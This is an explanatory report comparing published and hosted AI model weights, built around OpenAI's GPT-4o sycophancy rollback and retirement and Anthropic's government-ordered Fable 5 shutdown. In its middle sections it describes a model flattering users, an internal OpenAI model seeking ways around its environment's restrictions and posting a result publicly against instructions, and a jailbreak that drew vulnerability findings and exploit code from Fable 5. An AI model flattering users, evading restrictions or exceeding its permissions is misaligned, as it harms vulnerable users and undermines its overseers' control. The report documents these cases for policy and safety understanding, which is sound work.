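# Irrevocable release of AI model weights: continuity for users, lost recall for developers

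## What is guaranteed, and what is given up, when model weights are published?

An AI model of the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT consists mostly of a long list of numbers, called its weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs into useful outputs, and the final weights hold nearly everything the model has learned. Training is the expensive part, and the leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors. Running a finished model takes only the weights, a comparatively short program and suitable hardware, so anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it.

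A hosted model, or closed model, stays on computers that belong to the developer or its cloud partners. Users reach it through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone may download them. People often call such models "open source", but that term usually implies more. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, for instance, but under a restrictive licence and without the training code. Both categories can be divided further, but who can take a model away from whom depends on whether people can download it.

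*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) observes that a company can host a model for a year and then publish its weights, but once it has published them it cannot go back to offering only hosted access. Users of an open-weight model can keep using the same model whatever its developer or a government decides, but the developer can no longer switch the model off if it turns out to be dangerous.

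### From one file to many

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has about 405 billion weights. The space they take up depends on how many bits are used to store each one. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the memory needed to load the model at 810 gigabytes in its original 16-bit form and 405 gigabytes at 8 bits. That is a lot of memory for a laptop, but the whole model can fit on a USB stick, according to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

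A download puts a second, identical set of these numbers on someone else's disk. The copy sends no signal back to the developer and needs no permission to run. Its holder can copy it again, and very often changes it first. One common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware, but sometimes makes it perform worse. Holders also fine-tune models, which means training them further on new examples, and merge the weights of several models into one. Each of these changes produces a derivative model, a new file with somewhat different numbers, which its maker can upload for others to download and change again.

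Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, stress that because of this branching, the developer's safety tests on the original model provide little information about its descendants. Training on a few hundred examples can remove the behaviour that the tests measured. Public repositories now hold millions of models, and a substantial share of them descend from relatively few releases. A developer that wanted to recall a published model would have to recall its descendants as well.

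### What a host can do, and what remains of it

A host can control how its model is used because every request and answer passes through its machines, where it can inspect, block or change them. A downloaded copy runs elsewhere. Toh and Jain review a host's controls, from monitoring and rate limits to updating safeguards and discontinuing the model, and conclude that the developer loses each one over that copy. The developer keeps all of them over its own hosted service, even after publishing the weights.

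| Power | What the host of a model does | What becomes of it once others hold copies |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Logs requests and answers, and looks for abuse | Lost for copies on private machines; a cloud company that serves the model may still be able to watch |
| Limit | Caps requests, blocks accounts, filters inputs and outputs | Lost; a licence can forbid certain uses, but nothing in the file enforces it |
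| Patch | Corrects the model or its filters once, for every user | Shrinks to an offer: the developer publishes a corrected version, and each holder decides whether to adopt it |
| Roll back | Puts an earlier version back in place of a faulty one | Lost; each holder keeps whichever version they like |
| Suspend | Stops the service for a time, for some users or for all | Lost, except for the developer's own service |
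| Retire | Ends access for good, usually after notice | Lost; the developer can end its support, and the copies go on working |

Some monitoring is still possible after weights are published, because many people who use open-weight models run them on other people's computers. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) distinguish between running models on private computers, on general cloud services and through companies that specialise in serving models. The specialised companies know which models their customers use, and a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. But a user who wants to avoid scrutiny can run the model elsewhere.

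Developers can still patch a model after publishing its weights, but less effectively. When OpenAI rolled back a ChatGPT update in 2025 that had made the chatbot flatter its users, those users did not have to do anything. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a repaired version just as quickly, but as Tse and colleagues note, the repair works only where downstream developers choose to install it. Some will install it within days, but others will never hear of it, and anyone who downloaded the model because of the fault has good reason to refuse the repair.

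Hosted models are also vulnerable. Users get round their safeguards with cleverly worded prompts, and Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's safety training through its developer's own fine-tuning service. But a host that notices such an attack can close the account and change the service, whereas the developer of an open-weight model will probably not notice, and could not take either step if it did.

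### Withdrawal and recall

Suppose a thousand people download a published model before its developer discovers that it gives good instructions for causing serious harm. The developer can withdraw the model by deleting the download page, which ends further supply, at least from that page. The developer cannot recall the model, which would mean making it unusable for the thousand people who already have it. It could ask them to delete their copies, but those who comply are likely to be the ones who posed little danger. If the developer had hosted the model instead of publishing its weights, switching off its servers would have both withdrawn and recalled it.

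Kapoor and colleagues wrote in 2024 that a developer can work with the sites that distribute a model to stop further access, but cannot revoke existing copies, which users can keep sharing with one another. They called open release "irreversible". The same paper describes the benefits of open models at length, and finds that most existing studies had failed to show how much risk these models add beyond what people could already do with other tools.

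Official reports from the same period say much the same. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, published a report on open-weight models. Its chapter *Public Safety* says that a release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed", and adds that this is true of all digital data in the internet age. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 ruled out any "wholesale rollback of all existing copies", meaning a recall. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, repeated the point. Both editions list it among the key information in their section on open-weight models, and both acknowledge that removing a model from the main hosting sites deters many casual wrongdoers.

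In their framework, Tse and colleagues call a model "impossible to retract" once people have downloaded it. They wrote it jointly for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its own models. The point therefore doesn't come only from critics of open release, who have an obvious interest in stressing it.

Sources disagree about how to respond to developers' inability to recall published weights. NTIA recommended that the US government collect evidence on open-weight models and compare it with set thresholds, but did not call for restrictions at the time. Toh and Jain would not allow the public to download models at or near the frontier. Tse and colleagues take a middle position, in which developers who intend to publish a model's weights would count a capability as dangerous at a lower level than they otherwise would.

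### Why the two effects come together

There is a short argument that continuity for users and lost recall for developers are the same thing, which would mean that no better method of release could keep the first and remove the second.

1. A user has continuity only if nobody else can disable that user's copy.
2. A developer has the power of recall only if it can disable every copy, including those whose holders object.
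3. Publication gives the same file, on the same terms, to everyone who downloads it, whether a hospital that has come to depend on the model or an attacker who means to misuse it.

Publishing the weights therefore lets the hospital keep using the model, but it also means the developer can no longer recall any copy, including the attacker's.

The first two statements are close to definitions, and the powers they describe cannot both exist over the same copy. People can still dispute whether publication has to treat the hospital and the attacker alike. Tse and colleagues think it does. They sort the people who might misuse a model into four groups, from ordinary users to organisations with resources like a developer's, and observe that a release reaches all four at once, with "no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others".

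A developer might try to build such a mechanism into the file. Researchers have proposed encrypting a model's weights so that the model runs only after an authorised decryption step. If that worked, the developer could refuse the attacker and go on serving the hospital, but Tse and colleagues report that nobody has yet shown it working on a frontier model. Even perfect encryption would restore recall only by taking away continuity, because the hospital's copy would run only for as long as the keyholder allowed it to, and a government could order the keyholder to withdraw permission.

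A developer could screen people before giving them the weights, which would reduce the number of attackers who receive a copy. But this relies on everyone who passes the screening to keep the file private, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, in March 2023, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce. After sharing the file, the developer has no more control over a vetted holder's copy than over anyone else's.

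The argument does not establish how much either effect matters. If a model can do little harm in anyone's hands, developers lose little by giving up the power to recall it, and users still gain continuity.

### A user who needs only a fixed version

Many people who ask for continuity want something more modest. A researcher who measures how a model answers a set of questions, for example, needs others to be able to repeat the measurement on the same model. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) notes that providers of hosted models may update them without documenting the change, which makes earlier findings impossible to replicate. That project used four open-weight models for this reason. Kapoor and colleagues add that closed developers regularly retire models that published research depends on.

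This researcher needs a model that stays fixed, not necessarily a copy that nobody can take away. A host could keep a dated version unchanged and promise to serve it for ten years, while retaining the power to switch it off in an emergency. Part of the demand for open weights could therefore, in principle, be met without giving up recall. But a host can break its promise because it goes bankrupt, changes its mind or receives a government order, and a user who must be safe against all of these needs their own copy.

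Even then, continuity depends on hardware and on someone able to run the model. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the graphics processors needed for Llama 3.1 405B cost $200,000 or more, even at 8-bit precision. A user who cannot afford them has to rent the model from a cloud company, and keeps access only while some company is willing to serve it.

### Weights that someone steals

Theft of a hosted model's weights is an apparent counterexample, because the developer loses the power of recall but its customers gain no continuity. The developer can still retire the service the next day, leaving customers without the model even though the thief has a copy.

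When weights are stolen, continued access and lost recall still occur together, but in the thief's copy. The developer cannot recall a copy that someone else holds, and this benefits whoever holds it. Publication lets everyone who wants a copy have one, so users who depend on the model gain along with attackers. Theft gives a copy to the thief alone, which is the worst available arrangement for the public.

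The case also shows that a host can recall a model only if it has kept the weights secure. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights, though the 2025 edition of their report mentions that Llama 3.1 405B reportedly leaked before Meta published it. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Developers could make some of the necessary improvements fairly quickly, but others, such as securing the hardware supply chain, would probably take years.

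## What can a developer do when a hosted model misbehaves?

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Four days later, OpenAI announced that it had restored an earlier version. It explained the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Journalists later interviewed many of the people involved, so readers can follow the rollback almost day by day.

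### What the update changed, and why it passed

To make an update like this, OpenAI starts with a base model already trained on a large amount of text and trains it on examples of good answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals OpenAI chooses, and the weight it gives each one, shape how the finished model behaves.

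The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It also included changes meant to make better use of fresher data and of memory, which is what ChatGPT retains from a user's earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes favour answers that agree with them.

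The update then passed most of OpenAI's checks. Results were generally good in offline evaluations, in which staff run a model on fixed sets of questions before release, and in an A/B test, in which OpenAI gave a small number of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. Users in the trial preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

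The people who tried the model by hand were less satisfied. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in this testing. Employees, however, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found the model too eager to validate users and had opened an internal channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts agree that OpenAI chose to follow its favourable numbers over its testers' impressions, which the company later called the wrong decision.

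No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mostly checked for direct harm by malicious users, so a model that told ordinary users what they wanted to hear could pass all of them.

### From complaints to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon posted screenshots on Reddit and X. One user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised his clarity and self-trust, according to VentureBeat (2025). OpenAI monitored usage and user reports for two days and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong.

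OpenAI's first remedy, late on Sunday night, was to change the system prompt, a set of instructions that the host places before every conversation and users do not normally see. Changing it requires no new training and takes effect wherever the host runs the model. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, published a comparison of the old and new wording after someone had extracted both from the chatbot. The change replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" with one to be direct and avoid flattery. OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the fault. The problem lay in the weights, so the new prompt was a stopgap.

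OpenAI thought the stopgap removed much of the harm, but Joanne Jang, its head of model behaviour, said at the time that system prompts are too blunt to control subtle behaviour reliably. So on Monday 28 April OpenAI began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults. People had used the sycophantic version for up to three days before the stopgap, and some used it for another day or two until the rollback was complete.

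OpenAI doesn't say how much of the warning came from users. It mentions "early usage and internal signals, including user feedback", and in its first post it thanks everyone who had spoken up. Users have a larger part in press accounts. VentureBeat describes the rollback as a response to widespread reports, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that the complaints began right away. OpenAI had released the model even though its own testers had raised doubts, so it was probably the public complaints that changed the company's mind.

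Users' ratings had also helped cause the fault, and users in the trial had approved the result. People may well like a flattering answer, but they can recognise the pattern much more easily when they see strangers receiving equally extravagant praise for absurd ideas. This may be why public screenshots revealed the fault within days, after a controlled trial had missed it.

### What a rollback needs

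OpenAI could undo the April 2025 update for everyone because it controlled every running copy, had kept an earlier version it could restore, and had received a signal that something was wrong. Hosting a model guarantees only the first of these conditions. The other two were met in this case, but not completely.

The earlier version also had problems. OpenAI's first post described it as having "more balanced behavior", but Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that one of these was the late March update, which OpenAI had just restored. Going back further would have meant losing improvements in mathematics, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst of the sycophancy but left the rest. OpenAI did not release a less validating default model, GPT-5, until August, more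 than three months later. Experts told Fortune (2025) that fully addressing sycophancy would take more substantial changes to how developers train their models, which a new prompt or a rollback can't provide.

OpenAI was also slow to notice the problem. In March, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hosting the model let the company see every conversation, but its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search for signs of psychological distress.

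The April fault was also unusually easy to see. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute said people were talking about it because GPT-4o was very bad at being a sycophant, and that a future model might flatter skilfully enough to escape notice. The host of such a model could roll it back but wouldn't know there was a reason to.

Rolling back a model also cannot undo conversations people have already had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT; nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters describe ChatGPT as an echo chamber for some users throughout the spring and summer, mostly after the rollback of the April update. That update was in service for only a few days, and these figures do not measure its effect. The cases show that serious harm can build up while a developer has full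 control of its model but does not yet understand what is wrong with it.

### The same version as published weights

If OpenAI had also published the weights of the April version, it could still have changed the prompt and restored the March version in ChatGPT. Other people's copies would have been harder to correct or replace.

| Who uses the faulty version | Remedies that could reach them | What these would depend on |
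|---|---|---|
| People who use ChatGPT | The new prompt, then the rollback | Nothing on the users' part |
| Customers of another company that serves the model | The same remedies, if that company applies them | The company's willingness to switch versions |
| An organisation that runs its own copy | A warning, a suggested prompt, other weights to download | Its staff hearing of the fault and acting on it |
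| Users of a derivative model | A repair of that particular derivative | Its maker repeating the work |
| Someone who enjoys the flattery | The same offers as anyone else with a copy | That person giving up a version they prefer |

The last row matters most for this kind of fault, because some users, like attackers, would refuse a repair. A sycophantic model can harm the people who like it, and those most taken in by its praise would have the least reason to replace it. OpenAI could overrule their preference in ChatGPT, but if it had published the weights, it could only have tried to persuade them to switch.

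OpenAI would also have lost some of its evidence. Users would still have complained on Reddit and X, and researchers with their own copies might have posted careful measurements. But without logs from those copies, OpenAI could not have checked whether a new prompt had helped.

Publishing the weights would also have had an advantage, because hosting spread the fault as efficiently as the remedy. OpenAI released the update to its users in about a day, when 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Users did not choose it, and OpenAI later admitted that it had explained too little about the changes in its release notes. Someone running a downloaded copy of the March version would have kept that version until they decided to replace it. VentureBeat suggested that businesses that own their weights avoid the risk of a supplier changing a critical tool overnight. Some holders might also have trained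 the flattery out of their copies without waiting for OpenAI.

So the published version would probably have reached fewer people in its first days, but stayed in use longer among those it reached. Which outcome is worse depends on the fault. Hosting allowed a few days of bad advice to reach hundreds of millions of people, which is a large harm. But if a fault becomes more dangerous the longer people can exploit it, the ability to end all use matters more than a slow initial spread.

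### Suspending a model and bringing it back

A developer that has no suitable earlier version can suspend a model while fixing it. OpenAI did this in 2026 with an internal model designed to work on a problem for very long periods without supervision. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) reports that a limited group inside the company used the model under monitoring. The model sometimes kept looking for ways around the restrictions of its environment where earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught this behaviour, and the company paused access.

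Before restoring the model, the developer turned the incidents into new tests that resembled the long tasks on which the model had failed. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as a task went on, so it trained this one to retain them. It also added a monitor that reads the model's whole sequence of actions, because steps that are acceptable individually can add up to something nobody would have approved. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

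OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored access for a limited group, and in its July post it reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. This is the company's own account of its model, and it warns that a replay does not exactly reproduce the original conditions, so the test is encouraging but not conclusive.

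In this case, unlike the April rollback, OpenAI was watching a small deployment for trouble and did not have to wait for the public to complain. It could also leave the model switched off while it worked on the problem, because few people used the model and none of them were customers. A suspension is far more disruptive once the public depends on a model, as users of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found in June 2026.

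Even here, control over the model did not extend to everything it had produced. In one incident, the model posted a research result to a public website, although it had been told to share results only inside the company. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants in the same competition had already seen the method, and several built on it in record-setting entries. The result was harmless, but suspending the model would not have recalled a dangerous one.

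### Retirement as a safety measure

A developer can also retire a model because it no longer considers the model safe enough. GPT-4o is again the main example, although OpenAI never gave safety as the reason.

OpenAI first removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored the old model for paying customers. In September, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026), OpenAI announced that it would send some sensitive conversations to a different model regardless of which one the user had selected, and the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. A host can therefore withdraw a model from one kind of conversation and keep it available for the rest.

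The final notice came on 29 January 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, and gave these reasons:

- Newer models now had the warmth and creative support that had led users to ask for GPT-4o back.
- Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.
- Retiring old models would let the company concentrate on those that most people used.

These reasons concern product quality, demand and focus. The notice does not mention the cost of running an old model, though that may be part of what "focus" means. It does not mention any danger from GPT-4o either.

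Press reports suggest that safety played a part in GPT-4o's retirement. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials, in internal meetings, described the model's potential for harm as difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer alternatives. Altman said publicly in October that some users loved the model and that it was harming others. By the time of the retirement, a California judge had ruled to consolidate 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else.

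How OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT suggests mixed motives. It removed GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o4-mini on the same day, which looks like a routine retirement of older models. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's help page *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, and outside developers could still reach it through the API. An urgent safety recall would not normally leave such exceptions. But people had formed their attachments mainly in ChatGPT, so a company worried about vulnerable users might reasonably have started there. Safety probably contributed to the decision, but the public evidence doesn't show how much.

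Developers are affected by whether a company states a safety reason for retiring a model. A developer who builds a companionship app on a model through the API needs to know if its maker considers the model hard to make safe for vulnerable people, and a notice that cites only low demand omits that warning.

OpenAI's current API policy promises at least six months' notice before retiring a generally available model, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". The remaining dated versions of GPT-4o will shut down on 14 January 2027, three months after the notice of 14 October 2026, and the company gives no reason there for the shorter period. Versions that customers made by fine-tuning a hosted model shut down on the same schedule as the original. However, OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity and keep a model after its shutdown date.

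### What users lose

The protests of August 2025 show how people who rely on a model are affected when its developer removes it. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected 1,482 English-language posts on X with the hashtag #Keep4o over nine days. About 13% described practical dependence, for example on working methods built around GPT-4o's habits. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice "a huge blow". About 27% expressed emotional attachment, and some of these described the model as a friend or companion.

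The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who campaign under a hashtag are not typical users, so these percentages are weak evidence of how common such losses were. But the posts do describe different kinds of loss. Longer notice and a good replacement can help users who have to rebuild a way of working, but may do little for those who regard the old model as irreplaceable. Wu, who analysed 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026, similarly concludes that a technically newer version does not necessarily replace the old one for the people who used it.

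The trait that made GPT-4o dangerous to some people was also the one that others valued. One man told the Wall Street Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt, and called its removal "evil". Neither such testimony nor the lawsuits can establish whether the model did more good than harm. But accounts like his mean that removing the model for safety harmed people's welfare as well as inconvenienced them. The Decoder estimates that OpenAI's figure of 0.1% of users a day could represent hundreds of thousands of people.

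These attachments also make a developer slower to withdraw a model. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a study of the first reactions to the switch to GPT-5, considers why companies may keep such models in service longer than is technically optimal. OpenAI could have kept GPT-4o switched off in August 2025, but it brought the model back for another six months after customers objected. Competition added to the pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

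Users had little assurance that a model would stay available. In August 2025 OpenAI told VentureBeat that it had no current plans to deprecate older models in the API, and in October Altman promised to keep GPT-4o available to paying adults. In February 2026 OpenAI removed the model from ordinary ChatGPT accounts, and four days later it ended chatgpt-4o-latest, the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. OpenAI had said in March 2025 that it planned to bring that version's improvements to a dated model, which developers could have kept using unchanged. According to Wu, it never did, and the most recent fixed version of GPT-4o dates from November 2024. The later model that many of the protesters wanted to keep is therefore no longer available to them, even through the API.

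## What happened when a hosted model was switched off for everyone?

In June 2026, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, switched off its two newest models for every customer in the world to comply with a US government order. It had released them three days earlier. Most users did not regain access until 1 July. Anthropic had much less choice than OpenAI, which decided for itself when to withdraw GPT-4o.

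### The launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, the flaws that let an attacker misuse software. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic's own account of the episode, Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so only vetted members of a programme called Project Glasswing could use it, for defensive work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public.

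Fable's safeguards include classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look dangerous. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past them would still be far from anything useful in an attack. An older model, Claude Opus, answered the blocked requests instead. At launch, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that at least 95% of sessions ran entirely on Fable.

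Anthropic had warned that it probably could not make any model immune to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. It kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse. The company says that US and British government testers helped test the safeguards before release. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the US government had approved the launch (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

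### From a test report to a worldwide shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak. Through their prompts, they got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call scheduled to discuss something else.

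Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official said the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the fault or withdraw the model.

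Both models were still running at 5:21 p.m., when Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. Lutnick was using export controls, which require a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods or technology abroad. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that he required a licence before any foreign person could access either model, wherever that person lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. Reuters saw a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick cited the risk of use by military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern, and threatened criminal and civil penalties.

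Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, and by about 10 p.m. Fable's users had lost access. Lutnick had not ordered the company to cut off Americans, but his order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Many requests also reach Claude through other companies' software, where Anthropic may not know who typed them.

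To switch a model off for only some of its users, a host has to know who they are.

### The repair

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to a list of approved organisations. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, about 18 days after the shutdown.

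By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges these errors and promises to reduce them, but gives no figure for them.

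The classifier runs on the host's side, so it covered every user as soon as access returned. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* that people who run open models can easily remove such classifiers.

The suspension contributed less to the repair, because a host can add a classifier to a service while people are using it, just as OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt before its rollback. Switching Fable off prevented anyone from using the jailbreak while Anthropic worked on it. The value of that depends on how dangerous the jailbreak was, and most of the detailed public evidence about the danger comes from Anthropic.

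| Claim | Who makes it | Support or dispute from others |
|---|---|---|
| The jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work and no ability special to Mythos | Anthropic | Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared Amazon's report, agrees; Sacks said that it could make a cyber weapon operable |
| Weaker models can produce the same results | Anthropic, from its own tests | Many security professionals say much the same; Anthropic cites no government finding |
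| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | Government researchers tested the new safeguards, but Anthropic does not attribute the figure to them |
| Fable's safeguards, before and after the change, are "extraordinarily strong" | Anthropic, which says that government researchers agree | The government's reasons for lifting the controls refer more generally to "diversion risks" |

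The government researchers work at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department. If Anthropic reports their view correctly, Lutnick's own department considered the original safeguards very strong, although he had restricted the model over fears of misuse. Both can be true if the researchers formed their view after 12 June, or if even very strong safeguards seemed inadequate for so capable a model. Lutnick said little to show which explanation is right. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* notes that it was not immediately clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials to lift the controls.

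### Equivalents that nobody could recall

Anthropic also ran other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit the single flaw, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

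Kimi K2.7 matters most here because nobody could have switched off the copies that people had already downloaded. Lutnick could have sent similar letters about GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.8, and their hosts could have switched them off. An attacker who wanted the results in Amazon's report could have obtained them from Kimi throughout the suspension. If Anthropic's tests are right, recalling Fable took this particular ability away from almost nobody except Fable's users.

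The benefit of recalling a model therefore depends on how much more capable it is than the best model that cannot be recalled. That difference seems to have been close to zero for what the reported jailbreak unlocked, though it was probably large for the underlying model. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who led the public defence of Fable, said that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). If a jailbreak had unlocked that ability, attackers would have gained something they could not get from a downloadable model, and a recall would have taken it away.

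This larger danger helps explain the government's position. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. On this view, Amazon's finding mattered mainly as a sign that people could get past Fable's safeguards, and less for the few flaws it revealed. Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour, although it knew of none for Fable by 30 June.

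But this reasoning would justify keeping Fable off the market whether or not Amazon had found anything, since no developer can promise perfect safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued on the day of the order, argued that such a standard would essentially halt all new releases by leading developers. A consistent rule would need to specify how serious a jailbreak must be before a government intervenes. Anthropic has since begun drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The Amazon finding would score low on one of the scale's four criteria, which is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond what existing tools, including weaker models, already allow.

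Any advantage from recalling Mythos would also be temporary. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI* recommends assuming that other leading models are at most a few months behind, and Kahn expects an open model to be able to chain vulnerabilities into working attacks within months. Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, but the order of 12 June also took Mythos 5 away from the Project Glasswing members who were supposed to be doing that work.

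### What users lost

Fable 5 had been in service for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it as heavily as some people depended on GPT-4o. Anthropic's other models remained available. Businesses whose software automatically adopted the newest Claude model were in the worst position. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to find every system that called the suspended models and redirect it. They also had to check that the replacement met their promises to customers and any industry rules. These checks could take much longer than the switch itself, which could take minutes.

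Security professionals complained most publicly. On Sunday 14 June Stamos and others published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. The letter had over 40 signatories by that evening and nearly 150 two days later, including senior staff at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos. The signatories argued that the jailbreak allowed only the kind of code review defenders need every day, and that the government had taken the best models away from them "without any real risk to justify it". They accepted that governments might regulate AI, but wanted restrictions to rest on scientific evidence and a democratic process.

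The letter's signatories said that other models could do what Fable did in Amazon's tests, but also that losing Fable seriously weakened defenders. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if GPT-5.5 or Kimi is an adequate substitute for an attacker, a defender can use it too. Both can be true if Fable was better at other parts of defensive work, but then the order may also have hindered some attackers. Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted one another, according to SC Media. He added that most defenders had no access to Mythos to begin with.

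### GLM-5.2 arrives

On 13 June, the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2. At first only subscribers to Z.AI's coding service could use the model, although many accounts describe this as an open-weight release. The company published the weights on 16 June under a licence that allows almost any use (Willison 2026, *GLM-5.2 is probably the most powerful text-only open weights LLM*).

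Z.AI cited the suspension as evidence that customers could not rely on American models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, describe Z.AI's release as a response to the order, along with new models from the city government of Rio de Janeiro and the Japanese company Sakana. The order can have influenced only the timing and marketing of Z.AI's release, because a model with 753 billion weights takes too long to train for the work to have started after the order.

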